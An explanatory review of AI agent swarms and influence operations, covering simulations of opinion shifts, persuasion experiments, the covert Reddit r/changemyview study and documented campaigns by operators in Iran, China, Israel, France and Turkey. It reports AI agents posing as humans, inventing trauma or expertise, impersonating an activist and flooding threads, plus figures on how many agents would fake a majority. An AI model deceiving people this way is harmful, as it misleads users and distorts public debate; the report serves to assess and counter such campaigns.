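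The spiral works fastest when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 52 people in a discussion oppose the closure and 48 support it. Adding five agents to the supporters' side gives it a visible majority of 53 to 52, although the agents make up less than 5% of the accounts. If three opponents then keep quiet, the lead grows from one to four even though nobody has changed their mind, and more opponents may follow. With 70 opponents and 30 supporters, an operator would need 41 agents to create a majority.

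Position also matters in the model. The most central participant in the network determined the final consensus 60–70% of the time, so a well-placed bot has much more influence than one at the edge. The simulations show how silence could spread, but not whether real people fall silent this readily. Someone who posts under their own name in front of neighbours may have more to fear from being in the minority than someone who posts anonymously.

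These thresholds differ because the minority has a different task in each case. Silencing people only requires making them think they are outnumbered. Converting them, in the model of Xie and colleagues, requires reaching them repeatedly before the majority does. Changing a convention requires making it worthwhile for people to switch. The town's 200 agents make up 17% of the forum's accounts, which would be enough to silence or convert people but not to change a convention. None of the three figures includes the effect of a committed group on the other side, which any real dispute over a high street would have.

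### Simulations with language models

Researchers have recently replaced the simple rules in such models with language models that play the part of people and write their own posts. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated discussions among 200 such characters, which they based on the posting histories of Reddit users. They then added 80 AI agents that argued persistently against the initial majority. After 50 rounds, the share of simulated people who took the agents' side had changed as follows:

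| Topic | Agents' position | Share on agents' side without them | Share with 80 agents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The agents made up 29% of participants, more than the tipping point in Centola's experiment, but did not win a majority on any topic. They barely won anyone over on feminism, although a few supporters moved to an unclear position. He and colleagues suggest that capitalism was easiest to shift because the consensus behind it was weaker, but in their own results without the agents, 89% of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism and only 80% in favour of feminism.

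Further runs on abortion varied the number of agents. Among 200 simulated people, five or 20 agents made no detectable difference, 40 had a slight effect, and 80 and 160 had progressively larger ones. Posting less often also weakened the effect, and agents that posted only every eighth round had almost none. But in a separate test with 50 simulated people and a single agent, opposition to abortion was 10% when nobody saw the agent's posts and 43% when everyone did. At least in this simulation, one account can have more effect than 20 if everyone reads its posts and most people miss theirs.

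The effect could also outlast the campaign. When the 80 agents left after ten rounds, opposition ended only about one percentage point higher than it would have been without them, but when they left after 30, it ended 5.5 points higher. If real discussions worked this way, an operator could delete its accounts and opinion would still be changed, but the simulation ran for only 50 rounds and cannot show how long the change would last.

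*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a whole influence campaign, from studying the audience to adapting the message, on a much larger scale. In the main tests, 1,000 AI operators tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians on a social network. The researchers ran each scenario 13 times with the operators and 13 times without them, starting from the same population each time, and measured the civilians' attitudes on a scale from 0 to 10.

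The average shifts were small. The operators raised support for eating insects and trust in Russia by 0.13 points each, and in a separate scenario they lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. About half of the civilians had contact with an operator's account. A further run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators but no matching run without operators, so it shows that the software works at that size but not how far a larger campaign would move opinion.

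The characters in the experiment by He and colleagues are language models following instructions, not real people. They did not always start with the opinions they were assigned, scoring 0.68 for this on a measure where 1 would be perfect. They also can't close the app, ask a friend or walk down the high street and count the cars. A shift in their opinions may partly reflect how readily a language model goes along with the text it is given.

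In *IO Factory*, a language model judges how persuasive each post is. A formula then changes the civilian's attitude by multiplying that judgement by factors such as the civilian's trust in the source and a general rate of change that the researchers set in advance. Doubling that rate would double the effect of each post, even if the operators wrote the same words. Olejnik and colleagues therefore say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion, which only experiments with human participants can measure.

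## Do people change their views when AI agents join a discussion?

People can change their views after a single conversation with an AI agent. In ordinary use, such conversations are rare and the effect is small. Researchers know much less about what happens when many agents join a group discussion.

Suppose a member of the town forum opposes closing the high street, and the operator's agents argue with her for a week. She may come to favour the closure. She may still oppose it but believe that most of the town disagrees with her. Or she may keep both her opinion and her estimate of the town's, but stop posting. Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. The evidence is strongest for changed opinions, which researchers have measured in large randomised experiments. A few experiments suggest that planted comments can distort people's estimates of public opinion. The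 evidence that people fall silent comes mainly from surveys and simulations.

### Agreeing on how to describe a shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how a group settles on shared words, which is a simpler matter than political opinion. They recruited people from Chinese universities to play an online game in groups of 24, some of which included AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the players at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure, made of flat geometric pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents were playing.

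The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity between all the players' sentences in the last round, on a scale where identical sentences score 1:

| Agents' share | People | Agents | Final agreement | Change from people alone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
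| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

A few agents slightly improved agreement, while eight or twelve disrupted it. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but it formed around the agents' wording. The group with three agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 settled on words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

Part of that recovery comes from the number of agent pairs. In a group of 18 agents and six people, 153 of the 276 possible pairs consist of two agents, and only 15 consist of two people, so agents that resembled one another would keep the average high even if people ignored them. But in every group with at least eight agents, people moved further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards people's. With three agents the reverse seemed to be true, but three are too few to be sure.

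Chen and colleagues report that when agents made up 33.3% of a group, they contributed 60.7% of the final words after adjusting for group size. On this adjusted measure, 50% would mean that agents and people had contributed equally per head. For each word that lasted through the final five rounds, the researchers counted who had used it in the three rounds from its first appearance. A score of 60.7% corresponds to each agent having used such a word about one and a half times as often as each person. Since people outnumbered agents two to one, agents would account for roughly 44% of those early uses, still more than their share of the group.

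It took fewer agents to influence the wording of a discussion than its ideas. The researchers measured wording by counting words and ideas by grouping sentences by meaning. Eight agents influenced ideas less than wording, while twelve influenced ideas more. With eighteen, every idea that lasted had come from agents.

### Why people gave way

All the agents ran on the same language model, so their first descriptions were similar, while people's varied. The agents also changed their wording less as the game went on. A player who met a different partner each round would therefore hear much the same description from each agent but a different one from each person. Copying the agents became a good way to score points, even though no agent was trying to persuade anyone.

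People did resist at first. After the game, the researchers showed each person nine of their earlier exchanges and asked whether the partner was human and how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. People were about half a point less willing on a five-point scale if they thought the partner was an AI. They were more willing if the description was close to the group's average. Chen and colleagues interpret this as pressure to conform, which eventually outweighs people's resistance to AI.

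In the group with 18 agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI than from partners they thought were human. Yet they agreed less with the group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. They seem to have gone along with wording they did not much like. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* raises a similar problem with Asch's experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers after hearing others do so, but may not have changed their minds. The evidence that pressure grows with the number of agents is also weak, because the increase from three agents to 18 was not statistically significant.

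The researchers also tested whether the agents' behaviour mattered, using more groups of eight agents and 16 people. When they told agents to keep to their own wording, agreement fell by another 9.6%, but the agents' influence on ideas relative to their influence on words more than doubled. When they told agents to imitate their partners, agreement did not change significantly and this relative influence fell by 43%. The stubborn agents made up a third of the players, more than the quarter at which Centola and colleagues' committed minorities took over, but they were only told to be consistent and could still change.

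Replacing the model with a smaller, weaker version raised agreement from 0.534 to 0.725. The weaker agents could not keep their wording consistent from round to round, so they influenced people less, and people agreed with each other more easily. The agents' influence therefore depends on more than their number.

The experiment has serious limits. Chen and colleagues ran only one group of 24 for each condition. Players in a group influence one another, so a lucky description early on could shape the whole result, and another group with the same number of agents might behave differently. The lowest share is based on three agents and the highest on six people. Participants were at Chinese universities and wrote in English, which may have made a fluent partner's wording more attractive. Above all, nobody had a stake in whether the figure was a rabbit or a set of triangles, and the game paid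 people to match, whereas the forum member who opposes the street closure has reasons for her view and earns nothing by giving it up.

### Do several agents persuade more than one?

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues, including self-driving cars, with one, three or five AI agents. The agents made the same arguments in each case, so only the number of speakers differed. Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after the discussion.

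When the agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more participants rejected their arguments. Three agents were more persuasive than one on only one of the two topics, and with about 30 people in each group, a few unusual participants could change the result.

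The agents seem to have influenced people through social pressure. Participants felt more pressure to agree with groups of agents than with a single agent, though they did not rate the groups as more informative. One person with five agents compared them to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". In written answers, one of the 31 people with a single agent mentioned such pressure, compared with four of 33 with three agents and six of 30 with five.

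*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 127 people and three agents in a group chat. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two supported them. For a third group, the two supporters began opposing them during the conversation. On factual questions, people's opinions changed most and fastest when all three agents disagreed with them throughout. On questions about values, the differences between the groups were smaller and less consistent.

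This doesn't fit well with the idea that people mainly want to belong. If they did, agreement among agents should matter at least as much for values as for facts. Participants in Lee and Lee's experiment may instead have treated agreement as evidence, although it was weak evidence because all three agents ran on the same model. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes earlier research as similarly mixed on whether AI agents can create pressure to conform and whether people see their agreement as a sign of reliability.

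Unanimity can also backfire. Some of Lee and Lee's participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected that they were coordinating, and held their original view more firmly. Others dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and trusted the one that disagreed. An operator might therefore persuade more people with a few agents that seem to reach the same view independently than with many that repeat it.

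People in both experiments knew they were talking to AI, whereas an operator's personas pretend to be human. Disguised agents could have more influence if people resist partners they think are AI, as they did in the shape game. But people do not always resist AI they recognize. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that 70.2% of participants chose at least once to follow what they knew was a bot, which argued for accurate beliefs. Those who followed it tended to move closer to the truth, though people who were already open to its arguments may have been more likely to follow it.

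### The covert experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to join these debates. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the archive that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. The archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

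The researchers tested three kinds of reply. One was generic. Another was tailored to the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their past posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software produced 16 replies, used a language model to choose the best, and published it after a random delay.

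Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. Accounts posted 46 comments on average, so roughly one comment in eight to one in four would have earned a delta. This estimate is rough because the accounts may not all have posted equally often.

When the experiment became public, members objected that the researchers had profiled them and argued with them under false pretences, without their consent. In 43% of the comments, according to Jaidka and Ahmed, the agent claimed an identity or experience of its own, in some cases professional expertise or personal trauma. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called their conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

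The draft paper was also taken down, and without a peer-reviewed version the experiment cannot settle how persuasive covert agents are. Outsiders would need to know how often human replies earned deltas on similar posts, which the agents' totals don't show. The archive doesn't show which comments were personalised, so outsiders can't check whether profiling helped either. The agents also used false identities, and a fake trauma counsellor may persuade people through borrowed authority rather than a better argument. Even a complete paper couldn't have shown how long the changes lasted unless the researchers had followed up with people. Everyone who awarded a delta had also asked strangers to change their mind, which few people on a town forum do.

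### One conversation or eight weeks of hints

Researchers have much firmer evidence about conversations between one person and one chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how much people in Britain changed their agreement with political statements, on a scale of 0 to 100. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o model moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than reading a message it had written, which implies changes of about 10 and 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

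AI can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants were matched with a human persuader or an AI, without knowing which, and the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

Such conversations can affect what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot about a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who talked to one about something neutral. But the versions of the conversation that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. An operator could therefore collect signatures without changing many opinions, so a long list of names would not show that many people had changed their minds.

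All these experiments paid people to have a conversation they might never have chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the subject comes up naturally. They built a chatbot that could search the web and help with everyday tasks, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

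Eight weeks of hints shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the conversation moved support by 21 percentage points. The hints moved it by one point, too little to distinguish from no effect.

The hidden persuader had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussion, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. This explains only part of the difference between the hidden and open conversations, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did receive the hidden chatbot's arguments moved by just 0.068 standard deviations. A typical hidden conversation contained 54 words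 in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Fading over time could also explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had seen their last hint days or weeks before their opinions were measured. In an earlier test on the same platform, a conversation that favoured social media shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift remained three weeks later.

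Users also rated the hidden persuader as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to recommend it. A company that argued more forcefully might change more minds, but it would risk losing customers, whereas someone running disposable accounts on a forum has less to lose.

A forum operator's agents can also start arguments instead of waiting for the subject to come up, and they can pick people who already want to discuss the street. But most members will only skim a few posts. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three messages from others about basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs. The overall spread of opinion barely changed, and people moved slightly towards more balanced positions. The operator would probably have more success with members its agents could draw into long exchanges.

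### Misjudging what others think

Changing someone's impression of public opinion may take less effort than changing their own opinion. Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, found that just a few astroturfing comments could bias readers' perceptions in the campaign's intended direction. They also tested three ways of preparing readers for such comments, but only one worked, and its protection soon wore off.

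A larger experiment gives a less clear answer. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, showed 3,868 Americans three posts from a racial justice organisation. Participants saw either no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing comments under each post. The comments came from real Facebook users, not AI. Opposing comments shifted attitudes away from the organisation's position by 0.12 standard deviations and reduced the share of people willing to donate to it by 5.3 percentage points.

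Donati and Song also offered participants a bonus for accurately guessing how many others held a conservative view about racial inequality. After seeing opposing comments, Democrats guessed that progressive views were less common. Independents did not change their estimates, and any change among Republicans was too small to be sure of. Yet willingness to donate fell among both Democrats and Republicans. People can apparently turn against a cause without thinking the public has, perhaps because a comment gives them an argument or makes the organisation look less respectable.

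Neither experiment used AI agents, but this matters less here than for persuasion. If readers believe a comment comes from an ordinary person, its effect on their estimate should not depend on who really wrote it.

### Falling silent

Research on the spiral of silence has generally found that people speak more readily when they think others agree with them, though *Are Chinese Netizens Willing to Speak Out?* notes that the size of the effect varies. *Silence and Noise* (2026) asked social media users how the opinions they share compare with those they hold privately. People with larger audiences and less perceived support were less likely to express their opinions, and those who did often adjusted them to suit the group. This doesn't show that a lack of support caused people to stay silent, since those who rarely post may receive less support because others seldom hear from them.

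Visible opposition can instead bring out more support. In a separate experiment on Facebook, Donati and Song varied the comments under posts shown to about a million people. Two opposing comments raised the number of people who reacted, commented or shared from about 20 to 29 per 100,000, and most of the extra activity supported the original post. The opposing comments seem to have prompted some supporters to speak up. They may also have led others to keep quiet, but the experiment could not distinguish those people from the vast majority who would never have responded anyway.

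Contact with a machine might discourage people for other reasons. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small awards to Reddit users from accounts that either appeared human or announced themselves as bots. Across 2,442 cases, the awards did not make people more active. Users who learned that a bot had picked them by lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than users who received nothing. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this difference could be due to chance. Receiving a pointless award is also very different from arguing with 200 hostile accounts. None of these studies measured how many people stopped posting when a swarm joined a live discussion, so the 2–4% figure from Ross and colleagues' model remains untested on people.

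## What have AI-run influence campaigns achieved so far?

AI-run influence campaigns have produced a lot of material but, as far as anyone has measured, have reached few people. Investigators have found networks of a thousand personas, fake newsrooms that publish in 20 languages, and agents that open their own accounts. But they have not shown that any of these campaigns changed public opinion or the result of a vote.

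The best-studied campaign from before modern language models also had little measurable effect. Around the 2016 US presidential election, staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Twitter. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed the same Twitter users more than once and worked out which of the agency's posts could have appeared in their feeds. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans were exposed far more than others. The researchers detected no link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

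Most of a large total can therefore come from a small audience. Suppose a campaign's posts appear a million times in the feeds of 100,000 people, and 1% of those people receive 70% of the posts. Those 1,000 people would receive 700 posts each on average, and everyone else about three. But an effect too small for a survey to detect could still matter in a close election. Eady and colleagues measured attitudes and votes, but not whether fake accounts had pushed real people out of a discussion.

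### Agents that open their own accounts

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 18 September 2026) describes the clearest cases so far of agents running campaigns themselves. The article reports that groups in Iran, China and Israel built agents on Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating posts.

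People who knew about the campaigns also called them crude. The Iranian campaign, which Frenkel and colleagues describe as state-backed, targeted Americans. Its accounts posed as ordinary residents of big US cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers. That is a real audience if most of the followers were Americans, but the follower count doesn't show how many were, or how many read the posts. Much of the article relies on anonymous officials, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

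The newspaper traced two further campaigns to private companies in Israel. One of the companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm that former employees of the spyware company NSO Group founded in 2023. A US security official told Frenkel and colleagues that IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts, which replied to posts about Israel's coming national elections and published material both for and against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

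IntelEye disputes this. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI* (2026). Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. He described the project as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, in this case one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

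Posting for both sides is consistent with a test, but also with an attempt to attract attention or provoke arguments. Either way, agents commented in real discussions before an election, and the people who answered them presumably didn't know they were part of anyone's research. Sellek said the comments were not very successful at raising engagement. If his figures are right, IntelEye had to buy ten accounts for every one that worked.

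### From profile photos to whole newsrooms

Influence campaigns now normally make some use of AI. Meta could identify generative AI use in every network of coordinated inauthentic behaviour in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026). Some networks used little more than a computer-generated profile photo, while others had automated the production of text, images and video. Meta had not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale. This is compatible with the Times investigation, which describes a handful of early campaigns.

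In one of Meta's cases, a network based in Israel ran pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and political activists in several countries. Clusters of automated accounts then posted AI-written comments on this material to make it look popular and reach more people. The operators called the arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta thinks they worked for several paying clients. It linked the network to individuals in Israel but did not name a company, and neither Meta nor the Times identifies the network with IntelEye.

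Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts from this network. About 248,000 accounts had followed at least one of its Instagram accounts, and its operators had spent only about $100 on advertising. A network based in France and Spain had 14 accounts and 24 pages, but it spent about $21,400 on advertising, and about 184,200 accounts followed its pages. The comparison is rough because followers may be fake or inactive, but it suggests that an operator can build a large following with either many accounts or a few pages and an advertising budget.

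Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns from an earlier stage, when operators used the company's model, Claude, to write material or build software. In one, the operator ran about 70 fake news websites styled as independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on and shared the articles. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency.

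The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and adapted others from real reporting, sometimes turning one story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Most of the material Anthropic identified drew little response. Many of the X accounts' early followers were fake too.

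Anthropic linked another case to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company that sold access to a system for manipulating elections. The system mainly targeted Malaysia, where it managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site, and drew on census and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Customers could choose how many artificial views a politician's posts received, and one request was for a million. The system's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures. Even accurate figures would not show how many Malaysians saw the posts, because they would count the fake attention the accounts supplied.

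### How far did the campaigns spread?

Investigators often compare campaigns on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who later investigated influence operations for OpenAI, devised it in 2020 to measure how far material travels beyond the accounts that planted it. In outline, its six categories are:

1. The material stays within one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms but doesn't escape the campaign's own circle, or it spreads between communities on one platform.
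3. It appears on several platforms and reaches real audiences on them.
4. It moves into other media, such as newspapers or radio.
5. Celebrities or other very prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a change in policy or some other serious response, or creates a risk of violence.

OpenAI and Anthropic published the following ratings in 2026:

| Campaign | What it involved | Rated by | Category |
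|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan politics | Batches of 50 posts written to look spontaneous | Anthropic | One |
| US data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons from operators probably in China | OpenAI | One |
| Fake local newsrooms | About 70 websites and more than 300 X accounts | Anthropic | Two |
| Malaysian elections | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | Anthropic | Two |
| Exiled Iranian opposition | Impersonation, social media accounts and the group's own broadcasters | Anthropic | Two |
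| Russian-promoted "expert community" | A website, social media posts and Telegram channels | OpenAI | Three (lower end) |
| Bangladeshi politics | Automated fake news for video platforms | Anthropic | Three |
| Iranian state institutions | Planning and propaganda for many channels | Anthropic | Three |
| United Arab Emirates and Sudan | About 300 fake influencer accounts and a fake charity | Anthropic | Three |
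| Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Anthropic | Four |
| Iranian fake journalists | Seven bylines and nearly 100 articles | OpenAI | Four |

The campaigns with the most accounts did not get the highest ratings. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that, according to an investigation Anthropic cites, the Russian mercenary company Wagner set up in 2017. AI made the station's propaganda cheaper to produce, and the operator did not need to build an audience because the station already had a frequency and listeners. Across all its cases, Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the material.

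OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes how operators in Iran used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitches for seven fake journalists with Western names. Outlets around the world published nearly 100 of the articles. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists* (2026). The seven personas placed articles in outlets that a thousand unknown X accounts might never reach, though follower counts don't measure how many people read the articles.

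The other two campaigns OpenAI reported had less success. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users who were probably in China. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response. OpenAI depends on new data centres, so it has an interest in linking their critics to a foreign power, but it acknowledges that the operators exploited concerns Americans already had.

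The third case involved the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" and published an index of countries' sovereignty that flattered Russia. ChatGPT users in Russia wrote social media posts to promote it. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, according to *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The posts typically received few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A campaign can therefore be rated Category Three even if its audience is modest.

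Companies also apply the scale slightly differently. OpenAI puts a campaign in Category Three only if there is some sign that its material reached real audiences. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi campaign that rating because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that they reached people beyond the accounts that posted them. An earlier OpenAI rating also leaves doubt about how many people a campaign reached. OpenAI had put Newstop Africa, a news brand, in Category Three largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organisations. OpenAI (2025) reported that in August 2025 the brand's main X account had 172 followers and none of its posts had more than four reposts.

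None of the first five AI campaigns that OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, scored above two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), whereas two of the campaigns in the table scored four. This difference can't show whether the average campaign has become more successful, because companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic, for example, says it picked the most notable and novel ones.

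### Have hostile accounts been posting more?

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compared inauthentic X accounts that promoted Russia or China in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and found that they had cut their posting by half. This suggests that the cost of producing text was not the main limit on propagandists, at least on X. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. Two Six concludes that operators are mostly reusing old accounts, not having agents create new ones.

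The accounts seem to use AI to improve their posts. The share of pro-Russian accounts' original posts that contained images was more than four times as high as in 2024, and these accounts typically used six languages instead of two. Accounts on both sides posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if sleeping.

This did not win most of them an audience. The typical account received one like, share or other response for every three to 50 posts. But an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts each year had tens of thousands of followers and received 17 to 22 responses per post. Some of the responses came from other fake accounts, so the numbers from real people were lower.

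Two Six sells services for detecting this kind of activity. Its method counts only accounts that last and at least sometimes openly favour Russia or China. This leaves out some of the accounts that matter most here, such as disposable accounts that push a single story and accounts that pose as Americans and discuss only American politics. The method also misses about one in six of the accounts it is meant to find, and about one in seven of the accounts it flags is authentic. If AI makes some accounts look more human, the method could miss more of them over time, which would exaggerate the fall in posting.

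The findings on X are compatible with the Times investigation because Two Six measured ordinary practice among Russian and Chinese accounts on that one platform, while the newspaper described new experiments on several. Both are consistent with Schroeder and colleagues' report that clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale is lacking.

### The case for doubting the effects

Sceptics argue that propagandists were never short of material. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators to write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way. Meta gives the example of the Russian campaign Doppelganger, which tries to place large numbers of crude political advertisements. Meta says it usually blocks them before anyone sees them, and it would presumably block more advertisements of the same kind too.

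Demand is also limited, because people have only so much time for political material and most spend it on sources they already know. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that a greater supply of misleading material need not lead people to consume more of it. People who want stories that flatter their side could already find plenty, and others will mostly scroll past them. On this view, AI simplifies the production of material that was already easy to make, but an audience's trust is still hard to win.

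Fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI-generated ones in the 2024 US elections, according to *AI in State-Directed Influence* by BISI, a British research institute. BISI also notes that using AI does not consistently increase the response to a campaign. The election comparison shows that deceivers could manage without AI, though it is two years old and AI has since become much cheaper and more capable.

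A campaign that reaches an audience may still not change people's minds. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their influence on public opinion as an open question. Laboratory results don't settle it, because researchers paid participants to have those conversations. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case against the fear that a swarm could quickly change a large population's views than against the fear that an operator could dominate one discussion.

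### What follower counts miss

Accounts that mainly comment don't need followers, because everyone who opens a thread may see their comments. Suppose a local newspaper posts an article about closing the high street, 40 residents reply, and an operator then has 250 accounts reply once each. Those accounts would have written 86% of the comments. The campaign would probably rate Category One because it stayed within one community on one platform, even though it took over the residents' discussion.

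Several of the campaigns worked partly this way. IntelEye's agents commented on other people's posts, the Iranian accounts tagged journalists and politicians, and the fake newsrooms had more than 250 accounts for commenting and sharing. The investigators published figures for followers, views and responses. To measure crowding out, they would also need to know what share of a thread was fake, how far down real comments appeared and whether the people who wrote them came back. A campaign could do badly on the published figures and still drive people away, but this has not been shown.

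The scale also does not rate a campaign higher for endangering a small number of people. In the Iranian opposition campaign, operators had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. The operators also sent a false breaking-news headline to more than 30 of them at once. That is a tiny audience for propaganda, but false news from someone they trust could endanger people inside Iran.

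A fake persona with a small following can reach a very large audience if a prominent person reposts it. In the months before the 2026 US midterm elections, hundreds of accounts appeared that featured AI-generated supporters of Donald Trump. The president reposted material from at least one of them, according to The New York Times' *Hundreds of Fake Pro-Trump Avatars Emerge on Social Media* (2026). Category Five describes this kind of amplification. This doesn't show that one operator controlled the accounts or that the repost changed anyone's vote.

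Some campaigns may also have small audiences because investigators stopped them early. Anthropic can see an operator preparing material before any of it appears on social media, and it says it interrupted several campaigns before they could build a following. Nobody knows whether those campaigns would have grown, so they are poor evidence that AI campaigns fail when left alone.

Other campaigns are missing from the record. OpenAI and Anthropic can detect operators who use their models, but not those who run a downloaded model on their own computers, as the groups in the Times investigation did. OpenAI says China's strategy for such operations emphasises locally run Chinese models. Social media platforms can still find the accounts, whatever model writes the posts, and Meta says it caught networks through their behaviour. But the published cases probably overrepresent operators careless enough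 to use a closely watched American service.

Undetected campaigns can't count as successes either, and operators' own records are a poor substitute for independent evidence. Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe AI-generated material that "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection", according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). The documents show what the company wanted to build or sell, but not whether anyone in Taiwan or Hong Kong believed its personas. Operators also have reasons to impress whoever pays them. OpenAI found that the operators of both campaigns it exposed in October 2026 had used misleading methods to exaggerate their effectiveness.

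## Have public consultations and opinion surveys been flooded?

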